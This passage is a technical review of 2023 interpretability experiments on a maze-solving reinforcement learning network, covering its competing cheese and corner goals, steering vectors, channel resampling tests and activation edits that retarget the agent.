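Mini and colleagues conclude in the October paper that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. They argue that if a few maze features predict whether the mouse goes for the cheese, the choice depends on the situation and is not random. That is a reasonable argument against random switching between goals, but it does not establish that the goals change. The discounting agent described above has two fixed values and one rule for combining them, and a regression on c and k would predict its choices very well. The evidence that the network is not such an agent is that the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner also affects its choices, but a more elaborate fixed objective might account for that too.

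Peli and Alex themselves sketched one. Suppose the agent receives some value on every turn, more of it the closer it is to the corner, plus a fixed bonus for standing on the cheese. Suppose also that it discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. It would then be maximizing something like

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left[f(d_t) + C\cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{on the cheese at } t)\right],$$

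where dₜ is its distance from the corner on turn t and f falls as that distance grows. A detour to cheese near the corner would cost this agent little, because it would keep collecting corner value on the way, and a longer walk to the cheese would make the detour less attractive. This could explain the two strongest effects with one unchanging objective. Peli and Alex doubted that such a model would predict the mouse's choices well, but they agreed that it deserved a fair test. The April post does not fit one to the data.

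Peli and Alex preferred to describe the network in terms of shards. They suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. An agent with one consistent objective would not abandon a plan just because it had taken a few steps. They acknowledged that statistics from the decision square, which cover only one position per maze, cannot show such a change. Maps of the network's move probabilities on every free square could show it.

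Some mazes in the March post are hard to explain if the mouse has only two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. In one, a mouse only three squares north of the cheese went to the top-right corner instead. In another, the mouse often settled well below the corner region, without reaching the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the network's goals were not simply a combination of getting the cheese and going to the top right.

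A commenter on the April post raised a different objection, that the network might be too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. A stronger network might learn an explicit path-finding procedure, which would make its behavior easier to predict by treating it as a single-minded cheese-seeker. A team member replied that the network already reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. A version with a quarter of the channels in each layer did so too, which suggests that size was not the limit. The team member also thought it very unlikely that a deep convolutional network of this kind would learn an explicit search, because search is awkward to represent in one. Retraining the same architecture had produced similar behavior.

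The skeptic and the team member then tried to turn their disagreement into a bet on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. In Peli and Alex's comment thread, the skeptic offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3 on the same mazes would find the cheese in more than 90% of tests, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. The team member would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. The thread contains no result from such an experiment. A high score would show that the behavior depends on the algorithm, but not how many goals the original network has.

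They also disagreed about the effect of changing the training levels. The skeptic predicted that a small change, such as also placing cheese in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that nearly always goes to the cheese. The team member expected that many small changes would not do this, because even the 15×15 network sometimes went to the corner, but thought that scattering the possible cheese squares across the maze might work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2025 experiments partly support both views, since a small share of levels with displaced cheese was enough to produce cheese-seeking agents under regret-based training but not under ordinary training.

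## Spring 2023: steering vectors made from pairs of mazes

In the same months, the team also edited the network's activations. Mini and colleagues report that the team first tried a steering vector, which is the difference between a network's activations on two inputs. Researchers add this vector to the activations on later inputs, or subtract it, and see how the behavior changes. The network's weights stay the same. Turner borrowed the approach from research on a "truth vector" in language models. It suits mazes well because two maze pictures can differ in exactly one known object.

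### Making a cheese vector

To make a cheese vector, the researchers use two pictures of one maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start in both. They run a forward pass on each picture and record the activations at the layer halfway through the network. They then subtract the activations without the cheese from those with it to get the vector. On every later forward pass in that maze, they subtract this vector at the same layer and let the rest of the network run as usual. In the 7×7 maze from the first section, they would compute the vector with the mouse at (0,0) and still subtract it when the mouse reached (2,2).

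Let A(m, c, s) be the activations for a maze with walls m, cheese on square c and the mouse on square s. With s₀ for the start and ∅ for no cheese, the cheese vector v and the modified activations A′ are

$$v = A(m,c,s_0) - A(m,\varnothing,s_0), \qquad A'(m,c,s) = A(m,c,s) + \alpha v.$$

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried other values of α but found that these two worked best.

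The March post illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Later the mouse stands in the top-right corner with the cheese still visible, and the activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the network computes its move from those values.

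At the start square, the result of the subtraction is a foregone conclusion. There (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives (0, 2), exactly the activations without cheese, so the mouse has to act as if the maze had none. This would be true of any network, and it reveals nothing about this one. On other squares the subtraction could fail. Let D(s) be the amount that the cheese contributes to the activations when the mouse is on square s:

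$$D(s) = A(m,c,s) - A(m,\varnothing,s).$$

The cheese vector is D(s₀), so subtracting it on square s leaves

$$A(m,c,s) - v = A(m,\varnothing,s) + \left[D(s) - D(s_0)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the cheese's contribution completely only if the bracket is zero, meaning the cheese contributes the same amount as it did when the mouse was at the start. In the two-number example, the bracket is zero if the corner would have given (−1, −1) without cheese. If it would have given (−1, 0), the subtraction leaves an error of (0, −1), and nobody can tell from the algebra how the mouse will respond.

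The network's structure gives some reason to expect a small error. Each activation depends on a limited patch of the picture, so the mouse's position can alter the cheese's contribution to an activation only if the patch covers both. But with the 3×3 windows usual in IMPALA networks, the patches at this layer are already 45 pixels wide, or nearly 18 maze squares. All of the cheese's contribution could therefore change as the mouse moves in a small maze, while some of it cannot change in a big one.

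### The test on 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square, using the probabilities of moving toward the cheese and toward the top-right corner.

Across seeds 0 to 99, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of the cheese move from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move toward the corner rose substantially, while the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, stayed mostly the same. The cheese move became noticeably more likely in only one maze, seed 16, where its probability rose by 0.005.

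The unchanged third figure is evidence that the edit gave the mouse a different destination and did not merely damage its skill. A damaged network would probably have spread probability over several moves, including useless ones, but the edited network put almost all of it on the move that starts the shortest path to the corner.

Adding the vector did almost nothing. The team had first thought of it as a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the cheese move more likely. The probability of that move started at 0.81 or less in half of the mazes, so it could have risen in many of them.

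The team also worried that any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from seeking cheese. As a control, they added random numbers of about the same magnitude as the cheese vector's entries to the activations. The mouse's behavior became incoherent, with short arrows pointing in scattered directions on the map of its moves, whereas the arrows had stayed orderly when the team subtracted the cheese vector.

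This control rules out the crudest explanation, but random noise can disturb the activations for every part of the screen, whereas a cheese vector is zero wherever the patches don't include the cheese. A cheese vector from another maze is a closer comparison. When Mini and colleagues subtracted seed 0's vector from the activations in seed 3, the mouse behaved as before. The vector had realistic values, so its effect in seed 0 must depend on something specific to that maze. This comparison is also imperfect, because seed 3 is only a 5×5 maze and the vector may have acted mostly on the padding around it.

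### Does subtraction hide the cheese?

Peli Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place on the screen. Subtracting it would remove the signal for cheese there, while adding it would strengthen a signal that was already strong enough, which would explain why addition had no effect.

If this is right, a cheese vector should work in another maze where the cheese is in the same place. The walls in seeds 0 and 795 differ in layout and color, but the cheese is at the same position in the picture. The vector from seed 0 also worked in seed 795. But the unmodified mouse was only weakly attracted to the cheese in that maze, so there was little cheese-seeking to remove, and the result is less impressive than the one in seed 0.

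The match in position doesn't have to be exact. Mini and colleagues found that a vector often still worked when the cheese in the second maze was up to two squares away horizontally and vertically, though they give no success rate. This tolerance is plausible because the channels are coarse, so shifting the cheese by two squares moves the activation pattern by little more than one position.

A stricter test compares maps of the mouse's moves from every free square of a maze under two conditions. In the first, the researchers remove the cheese from the picture and leave the network alone. In the second, the cheese is visible but they subtract the vector. If subtraction only hides the cheese, the two maps should be identical. In seeds 0 and 12 they practically were. In seed 7 they differed, which Mini and colleagues say happened in a few mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is a good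 but incomplete approximation of what subtracting the vector does.

Seed 7 is a 5×5 maze, about 13 pixels across, so the mouse is always close to the cheese. The algebra gives the least reason to expect perfect erasure when the two are close. One maze can't establish that size causes the failures. The team could have checked by plotting the difference between the two maps against maze size or the mouse's distance from the cheese, since both are known for every square.

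The hidden-cheese reading also affects what the 100-maze result shows about goals, because an agent can change its route without changing what it values. Suppose a mouse prefers the cheese and goes to the corner only when it sees none. Hiding the cheese from this mouse at (2,2) would make it go up, exactly as removing its desire for cheese would. Turner called such vectors "motivational", and the team described the technique as editing the network's values, but the near-perfect matches in seeds 0 and 12 favor the simpler explanation that the edit removed information about the cheese.

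### The choice of layer

A commenter on the March post predicted that the trick would work at almost any layer. Subtracting the cheese from the image would erase it, and the same should hold in later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the picture. The commenter inferred that the first layer where the trick fails would show where the network has begun to plan its moves.

The team's experience was different. Turner said they tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and chose the one that looked interesting. In a later comment, he recalled that only that layer gave good results. He thought the vector didn't really work at other layers, though he hadn't checked recently.

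The algebra supports the commenter's claim for the earliest layers. In the input image, the cheese contributes the same pixels wherever the mouse is, unless the mouse is covering them. After one convolution, only a mouse right beside the cheese could change the cheese's contribution. Subtracting the vector at these layers must therefore hide the cheese almost perfectly, provided that the edit covers everything passed on to later layers.

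That condition fails at many points in this network because its residual blocks each compute a correction to their input and then add the input back. If researchers subtract a cheese vector from the correction alone, the input still carries information about the cheese, and the mouse can still find it. Someone who tried every layer would see the subtraction fail at several of them for this reason, which would not be evidence of planning. The team chose a layer directly after one of these additions, so the edit there applies to both the input and the correction.

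Even at suitable points, a failure wouldn't necessarily show where planning starts. The trick stops being exact as soon as some activations depend on the mouse and the cheese in combination. Route planning would produce such activations, but so would a simple detector for cheese next to the mouse. To learn more, researchers would have to repeat the 100-maze test after each residual block and see how the loss of accuracy varies with the distance between the mouse and the cheese.

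### The other networks

Before looking at the 14 other networks in Langosco and colleagues' series, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly reduce cheese-seeking in at least seven of them. The subtraction did so in nearly all of them. The result was unclear only for the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, because they had little or no cheese-seeking to reduce.

The result makes it unlikely that the cheese vector depends on an accident in the 5×5 network's training. But Turner judged the effect by looking at maps and did not repeat the 100-maze measurement. The networks also share an architecture and a training procedure, so they can't show whether the method would work on a very different kind of agent.

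Two exceptions matter for the hidden-cheese reading. In the 14×14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese, and Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might be better. Simply hiding the cheese would not be expected to cause avoidance, but subtracting more than the cheese had contributed could. In the 6×6 network, adding the vector made the mouse seek the cheese more strongly in seed 0, which had not happened with the 5×5 network. Strengthening the signal for visible cheese can therefore sometimes still affect the mouse's behavior.

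### The top-right vector

Turner hoped the method would extend far beyond mazes. The team's "algebraic value-editing conjecture" was that equally simple additions and subtractions could deeply change properties of a model that matter for safety. For example, researchers might compare prompts that lead a language model to nice and not-nice answers, then add the resulting "niceness vector". Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% after failing to find other useful vectors in the maze network, then raised it to 65% after seeing new results and related research.

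One of the new results came from a challenge by a teammate, who said that if the conjecture was true, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner agreed that he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He thought for five minutes, and his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

The idea relied on something Grietzer had noticed. The most top-right square that the mouse can reach is often some way from the absolute corner of the game's grid, and the mouse was more inclined to go to the top right when the two were closer together. Turner therefore made a copy of a maze and opened a corridor in it to the absolute corner. The mouse stood at the start in both versions, and the cheese stayed where it was. With m′ for the walls of the copy, the top-right vector is

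$$u = A(m',c,s_0) - A(m,c,s_0).$$

The main text of the October paper gives the two mazes in the opposite order and leaves out the cheese in the copy, but its appendix gives the same order as Turner's post. Turner found that an isolated open square in the corner was not enough, so the corridor is essential.

In seed 0, the unmodified mouse settled well below the top-right corner. With the vector added, it went all the way up to the corner. The same edit drew the mouse to the corner in seeds 2 and 22, but had no effect in seed 1, a 3×3 maze. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the move toward the corner more likely at the decision square, but subtracting it did not make that move less likely.

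Turner also varied the strength of the edit in seed 0.

| Coefficient | Effect of adding the top-right vector in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Behavior mostly unaffected, but up is more likely in the right-most column |
| 20 | Moves down and left become much more likely |

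A coefficient of 1 has a special status that may explain why the team gained nothing by tuning it. At the start square, adding the vector once gives exactly the activations for the maze with the corridor:

$$A(m,c,s_0) + u = A(m',c,s_0).$$

The mouse must therefore make the same choice there as it would if the corridor existed. With a coefficient of 20, the activations were far from those of either maze and the mouse went astray, as one would expect, but it surprisingly still behaved sensibly with a coefficient of 10.

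### Why each vector works in only one direction

Turner did not know why subtracting the top-right vector had no effect, or why adding the cheese vector had none. The same algebra gives part of the answer. At the start square, subtracting the cheese vector produces the activations of a real picture, the maze without cheese. Adding the top-right vector also produces those of a real picture, the maze with the corridor. The opposite edits give

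$$2A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0) \quad\text{and}\quad 2A(m,c,s_0)-A(m',c,s_0),$$

which need not match any picture at all. The edits that worked were those whose result at the start the team could have found by redrawing the maze. This doesn't explain why the opposite edits left the mouse's behavior intact when they might have scrambled it.

A commenter on Turner's post suggested that adding the top-right vector creates the illusion of a path, while subtracting it changes nothing because there is no path to remove. Another commenter pointed to the network's ReLU steps, which replace every negative number with zero, so lowering an already negative activation makes no difference after such a step. That could explain why subtraction failed, but a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector failed. Negative values can also bypass the next ReLU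 through the residual block's addition.

In the October paper, Mini and colleagues offer a different hypothesis about what the vector changes. They suggest that the network keeps track of how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that the vector raises this priority. One of the commenters had already suggested another possibility, that the agent's values might stay the same while its view of the maze changes. The commenter gave the simple example of an agent that values each square at x + y, plus 10 if it has found the cheese.

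In the 7×7 maze, the corner at (6,6) would be worth 12 to this agent. The cheese at (2,0) would also be worth 12 (2 + 10), so the agent would have no preference between them. If an edit made the agent treat a corridor up to (6,8) as open, the top right would be worth 14 and the agent would go there, even though its values had not changed.

The failed subtraction counts against the priority hypothesis. If the unmodified network gives the corner some priority, lowering that priority should make the mouse less inclined to go there. A commenter drew the same conclusion and suggested repeating the experiment in a later layer, where the network might already have turned information about paths into an attraction to the corner. Another useful test would subtract the vector in a maze that really has the corridor, with the mouse far from the start. If the illusion account is right, the mouse should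 then act as if the corridor were closed.

### Moving the top-right vector between mazes

The vector from seed 0 also worked in seed 2. In seed 28 it made the mouse go up and then right, but not quite to the corner. Turner was puzzled that the vector transferred, because he would have expected an attraction to the top right to be entangled with information about a particular maze's walls.

The strangest transfer was from seed 1 to the much larger seed 60, where the vector sent the mouse competently to the middle of the maze. A general desire for the top right would not explain this, but padding probably does. The game pads a small maze by drawing it in the center of the grid, so if the added path stayed near the 3×3 maze, the vector would mark a place near the middle of the larger one. The mouse may have gone to the place on the screen where the two original pictures differed.

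The two vectors also worked together. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team was surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. At the start square, the combined result is

$$A(m,c,s_0)-v+u = A(m,\varnothing,s_0)+\left[A(m',c,s_0)-A(m,c,s_0)\right].$$

If the corridor changes the activations by the same amount with or without cheese, the result equals the activations for a maze that has the corridor and no cheese. This condition should nearly hold when the cheese and the corridor are far apart, because few patches of the picture contain both. The team's examples show that the effects can combine, but in the October paper the team claims only that they "sometimes" avoid interfering. Cheese close to the corner would be a harder test.

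In May 2023, Turner and others applied the method to the language model GPT-2-XL, using pairs of prompts instead of mazes. Work on Llama-2 followed. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering worked on average, but its effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended.

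## Spring 2023: finding and testing the channels that track the cheese

Subtracting a cheese vector could make the mouse ignore the cheese, but it changed thousands of activations at once and couldn't send the mouse to a place the researchers chose. They wanted finer control, so they looked for individual channels whose activations depended on where the cheese was.

### Channel 55

Ulisse Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Turner had built a display of the activations that updated with every edit, so a researcher could move the cheese and immediately see which activations changed. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. In channel 55 he found positive activations where the cheese was, usually about 0.6, and negative activations elsewhere, usually about −0.2.

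As Mini and colleagues describe in the March post, Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero (zero-ablation) and compared maps of the mouse's moves in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, and he noticed no other change. A small effect would make sense if other channels also carry the cheese's position, because the network can still use them.

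Zeroing suits channel 55 fairly well. The next part of the network begins with a ReLU, so it normally receives about 0.6 from this channel near the cheese and 0 elsewhere. With the channel zeroed, it receives 0 everywhere, much as it would if the maze had no cheese. But another route bypasses the ReLU and also carries the channel's negative values, so a grid of exact zeros is an unusual input there.

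### Choosing eleven channels by eye

Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels at this layer. In eleven of them, the positive activations visibly moved when the cheese moved. These cheese-tracking channels are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues state in the October paper that they chose the channels by visual inspection. They set no numerical threshold, so someone else might have chosen a different set, and some of the other 117 channels may track the cheese more faintly.

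Because the position of the cheese is known, a numerical test would have been easy to build. Number the columns of the game's grid from 0 to 24 and the rows likewise. Cheese at (x, y) then has its center at

$$(u,v) = \tfrac{16}{25}\left(x+\tfrac12,\; y+\tfrac12\right)$$

on the 16×16 grid of a channel, measured from the same corner. Moving the cheese five squares to the left should therefore move a tracking channel's peak 3.2 positions to the left. A researcher could place the cheese on 20 widely spread squares of one large maze and count how often a channel's highest activation falls within one position of the predicted one.

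A peak that landed at random would fall in that 3×3 block at most 9 times in 256, or 3.5%. A channel would score five or more hits out of 20 by luck only about once in 1,900 tries, so a threshold of five would let through fewer than 0.1 of the 128 channels by chance, on average. But real channels don't peak at random. One that always peaks at the top right would score a hit whenever the cheese was there. To allow for this, the researcher could shuffle the list of cheese positions many times and keep only the channels that score much better with the true list than with the shuffled ones. The researcher could also rank the channels by their hit counts, and repeat the count on new mazes to check the selection.

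*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a post from July 2023, describes a numerical search of the same network, but in a later layer and for a different property. Its author drew two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The post suggests comparing how much each activation differs between the two mazes with how much it normally varies across random mazes. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 differed greatly. When the author rotated the two mazes, the channel's activations summed to at least 35 if the path to the cheese led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 if it led in another direction.

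The author then zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where a tendency to go up is usually harmful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. A numerical search can find a channel that affects behavior, but which channel it finds depends on what differs between the chosen pictures. In this pair, the cheese stayed in one place and the route changed, so the search found a channel related to the direction of travel. A search for channels that track the cheese would need pairs with the same walls but the cheese in different places.

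### From zeroing to resampling

Zero-ablation shows how the network behaves without a channel, but the team also wanted to know what information the channel contributes, and whether that includes anything besides the position of the cheese. Zeroing can also be misleading about a channel's importance. According to the July post, it makes little sense for channels that never come near zero, such as one in the last convolutional layer whose values ranged from about 20 to 55.

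The team instead used resampling, which replaces chosen activations with those the network computes on another maze. They took the idea from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which describes a general way to test explanations of neural networks. A researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The diagram determines which activations should be interchangeable. For example, if a part is supposed to compute only whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. If a part is supposed to be unimportant, its activations should be replaceable with those from any other input.

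The full procedure makes such swaps at random wherever the explanation permits them, working back from the network's output to its input. It then compares the network's performance with and without the swaps. A large drop counts against the explanation. Redwood Research concede that an incorrect explanation can sometimes pass.

They swapped in activations from other inputs because these keep the values and variation that a part of the network normally has, and lose only the connection to the present input. Setting a part to zero or to its average can give later layers numbers they never otherwise receive, with unpredictable effects on performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose another way to disable parts of a network and report that it measures a part's importance better than earlier methods.

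### What the swap tests

Mini and colleagues hypothesized that the eleven channels' effect on the mouse's moves depends only on where the cheese is in the picture, while the other 117 channels may depend on anything in it. To test this, they generated a second maze, the donor, with the cheese in the same place and possibly nothing else in common. They ran the network on the donor and stored the eleven channels' 2,816 activations. Then they drew the mouse on each free square of the original maze and ran the network, replacing those 2,816 activations with the stored ones and leaving the other 29,952 unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse's moves should stay the same.

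A channel that had no influence on the mouse would pass this test, so the team also took activations from donors with the cheese elsewhere. In the 7×7 maze from the first section, where the cheese is at (2,0), a donor with its cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's choice at the decision square unchanged. A donor with its cheese at (6,4) should make the mouse more likely to go up from that square, even though the picture still shows the cheese at (2,0) and the other 117 channels may still carry that position.

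The hypothesis can't be literally true of every activation in the eleven channels. According to the March post, a piece of cheese in the middle of the screen can affect only 100 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the top-left corner only 25. The rest depend on the walls, the padding and the mouse. A same-place swap changes many of these other activations, so the hypothesis is in effect that later layers make almost no use of them. Mini and colleagues suspected this was true of channel 55's negative values, which they thought might be "random garbage".

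The swaps looked convincing in individual mazes. In seed 0, activations from a donor maze with cheese in the same place changed the move probabilities by an average of 0.2%, and the two maps of the mouse's moves were almost identical. When the donor's cheese was elsewhere, the average change was 1.3%, and the mouse ignored the real cheese and headed for the top right. In seed 60, the team swapped only channels 42, 55, 77 and 88. The average change was 0.3% when the donor's cheese was in the same place and 1.0% when it was elsewhere, and in the second case the mouse turned toward the donor's cheese position.

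Further examples in the October paper suggest that the position of the donor's cheese matters in much the same way as the position of real cheese. When the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to it. When it was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, which fits how the network usually ignores distant cheese. These results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the swap merely hides the real cheese, because a mouse with no cheese in view goes to the top right anyway. The best evidence against that explanation comes from mazes like seed 60, where the mouse turns toward a new place that isn't on its usual route.

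### The two measurements

Mini and colleagues measured the effect of the swaps in two ways. In 200 mazes, they checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. In the first 30 mazes, they also measured how much the move probabilities changed on every free square and took the average. The measure for one square is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With π for the original probabilities, π′ for those after the swap and N for the number of free squares, the average for a maze is

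$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac12\sum_{a}\left|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right|.$$

As a control, the team repeated the second measurement with eleven channels picked at random from the other 117. Cheese was the only source of reward in training, so they thought most channels might depend on its position. The last column of the table gives the same-place figure divided by the different-place figure. This ratio would be zero if the swapped channels affected behavior only through the position of the cheese.

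| Channels swapped and measure | Same place | Different place | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking: top move at the decision square changed | 11% | 40% | 28% |
| Eleven cheese-tracking: average change over all squares | 0.88% | 1.26% | 70% |
| Eleven random: average change over all squares | 0.60% | 0.54% | 111% |
| Channel 55 alone: average change | 0.18% | 0.31% | 58% |
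| Channel 52 alone, a channel picked at random: average change | 0.06% | 0.06% | 100% |

If each maze counts once, the top move at the decision square changed in 22 mazes with same-place donors and in 80 with different-place donors, a gap of about seven standard errors. The averages support the hypothesis less strongly. Keeping the cheese in place removes only 30% of the effect, and the cheese-tracking channels disturb the mouse more in the same-place test than random channels do. Turner thought these figures were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

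The 40% has no obvious maximum to compare it with, because even an optimal cheese-seeker would not always change its move when the cheese moved. In the 7×7 maze, the cheese could move to 29 squares other than the decision square. Nine of these are in the branch to the right of the decision square, so the mouse should still go right in 9 of the 29 cases. The trained network also often ignores the cheese. The team could find the realistic maximum by moving the real cheese to the donor's position and counting how often the top move changes.

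The count also leaves out the direction of the change. The 40% would include a mouse that turned from the cheese toward the corner because the swap hid the cheese, as well as one that turned toward the donor's cheese. Breadth-first search gives the correct move toward the donor's cheese position, so one could count only the changes that match that move.

### Why one result is stronger than the other

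Averaging over all squares dilutes the effect of the cheese. If the cheese moves from (2,0) to (6,4) in the 7×7 maze, an optimal cheese-seeker changes its move on only 11 of the 31 free squares, those between the two positions. The share is probably smaller for the trained network, which heads for the top right from many squares wherever the cheese is.

This small average difference could hide a large effect on a few squares. Suppose any swap disturbs every square by 0.88% on average, and moving the cheese has an additional effect on only a fraction f of the squares. To produce the observed difference of 0.38 percentage points, the additional effect on those squares must average 0.38/f points, which is 7.6 points if f is 5% and 19 points if f is 2%. In seed 0, an average change of 1.3% was enough to send the mouse to a different destination.

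The decision-square measure avoids most of this dilution by using only one square, where the mouse's destination matters. It is also insensitive to small changes, because shifting one percentage point of probability between moves rarely changes which move is most probable. The remaining 11% is too large to dismiss. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that the eleven channels also weakly affect the mouse through something other than the position of the cheese. They report no random-channel control for this measure, so it is unclear whether eleven randomly chosen channels would have changed the most probable move as often.

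The team also suggested that they had probably chosen channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse, since channel 52 had much less effect than channel 55 wherever the donor's cheese was. This could explain why the same-place figure is higher for the cheese-tracking channels (0.88%) than for random ones (0.60%), but it doesn't reconcile that figure with the strict form of the hypothesis. If the channels passed on only the position of the cheese, a same-place swap would have no effect, however influential they were. Greater influence alone also doesn't explain why their effect grew by 43% when the donor's cheese was elsewhere, since the effect of the random channels shrank slightly. Together, the averages suggest that these channels carry the position of the cheese along with something else that affects the mouse.

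The choice of donors may have weakened the different-place result too. The March post describes one donor for all eleven channels, but the October paper's appendix, which gives the same four averages, describes generating new donors for each channel. If the team followed the appendix, the channels could have marked up to eleven places at once in the different-place test, and the mouse couldn't have gone to all of them. At least three of the first 30 mazes are also only 3×3 and sit in the middle of the padded grid, so a random donor's cheese would usually fall in the padding, where the mouse can't go.

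Same-place swaps changed several things besides the walls. The March post says that mazes vary in color and that the team stored the donor's activations from a single forward pass, then used them for every position of the mouse in the original maze. A channel that responded to the mouse would have carried an outdated mouse position. The maze editor could separate these causes. For example, a researcher could isolate the mouse's effect by using the original maze, with the mouse at the start, as the donor. The mouse's position would explain most of the disturbance if it remained about as large, while the walls and colors would be the more likely cause if it nearly vanished.

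### Comparing where the mouse ends up

A commenter on the March post also worried that many small changes on unimportant squares could outweigh a few important ones. The commenter suggested comparing the mouse's stationary distribution before and after a swap. This is the share of time the mouse would spend on each square if it kept moving forever. Squares that the mouse almost never visits would then have almost no effect on the comparison.

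The calculation starts from the map of move probabilities that the team already had. From it, one can make a table P with the probability of going from each square to each other square in one step. In the largest mazes this is a 337×337 table, but the mouse can only stay put or move to a neighboring square, so at most 1,009 of its 113,569 entries are above zero. If μ₀ lists the probabilities of the mouse's starting squares, its probabilities after t steps are

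$$\mu_t=\mu_0P^t.$$

The commenter pointed out that multiplying the table by itself a few times approximates the long-run result.

The absence of loops makes the stationary distribution especially simple. In the long run, the mouse must cross between two neighboring squares a and b equally often in each direction, because there is no other way around. Therefore

$$\frac{\mu(b)}{\mu(a)}=\frac{P(a\to b)}{P(b\to a)}.$$

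The invented agent described earlier goes right at (2,2) with probability 0.60 and up with probability 0.30. If a swap exchanged these probabilities and changed nothing else, the total variation distance would be 30% on that square and just under 1% averaged over the maze's 31 squares, about the size of the effects in the 30 mazes. But in the long run, the time the mouse spends in the right-hand branch relative to the upper one would fall by a factor of four.

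The proposal has a flaw if applied literally, because reaching the cheese ends the episode. The network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so a mouse with unlimited time would eventually reach the cheese in any maze. All of the long-run probability would then be on the cheese square, with or without the swap. A researcher could treat the cheese as an ordinary square, or stop after a fixed number of steps and compare the probability of the mouse being on each square before and after the swap. The second option would also show whether the swap made the mouse more likely to reach the donor's cheese position or only less likely to reach the real cheese.

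## 2023: redirecting the agent and scoring it on the shortest path

The swaps in the previous section copied whole channels from one maze into another. Turner suspected that a much smaller change would be enough. If channel 55 marks the cheese with positive activations, then putting a positive activation somewhere else might send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues recount in the March post that he tried this before writing down a prediction, and that it often worked. The team calls it retargeting, which means changing the agent's activations, without retraining it, so that it heads for a chosen square.

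The researchers set one activation in channel 55, at the layer halfway through the network, to +5.5. The remaining layers then compute the move from the altered activations. The researchers repeat the edit at every step, wherever the mouse is. They leave the other 32,767 activations unchanged, so any real cheese in the picture still shows up in the cheese-tracking channels. The edited value is about nine times the 0.6 that channel 55 usually has at the cheese. The researchers chose it by hand after trying a range of sizes on seed 0.

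### From a maze square to an activation

To aim the edit, a researcher needs to know which of the channel's 256 activations corresponds to the target square. Mini and colleagues map the 25×25 game grid linearly onto the channel's 16×16 grid, with the same scaling as the formula in the previous section. With columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left, the researcher adds 0.5 to the target's column and row numbers, multiplies both by 0.64 and rounds down. The result is the position of the activation whose part of the screen contains the center of the target square.

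The 7×7 maze from the first section has nine squares of padding on every side, so its square (6,4) is at (15,13) on the game grid. Multiplying the square's center, (15.5, 13.5), by 0.64 gives (9.92, 8.64), which rounds down to (9,8), the activation the researcher would edit. The neighboring square (5,4) gives (9.28, 8.64), which rounds down to the same activation, so no single-activation edit can distinguish the two squares. The maze's 31 free squares share only 16 activations.

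This sharing does little harm, because free squares with the same activation are never more than two steps apart. Each activation covers at most a two-by-two block of squares. In a maze with a room on every other square, such a block holds one room, up to two openings next to that room, and one square that is always wall.

The cheese square (2,0) and the decision square (2,2) correspond to neighboring activations in the channel, (7,6) and (7,7), but walls force the mouse to take six steps from one square to the other. An error of one position in the channel can therefore put the target in a different corridor. Real cheese produces a small cluster of positive values, which could indicate its position more precisely than a single edited activation can.

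### Editing seven or eleven channels

Mini and colleagues tested three versions of the edit. They call the group of seven the "effective" channels.

| Channels edited | Value set in each | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | +2.3 | 16.1 |
| All eleven cheese-tracking channels | +1.0 | 11.0 |

In the March post, the team found that editing channel 88 alone had almost the same effect as editing channel 55. But editing channel 42 had a very different effect, which seemed confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team did not know how to steer the mouse reliably with it.

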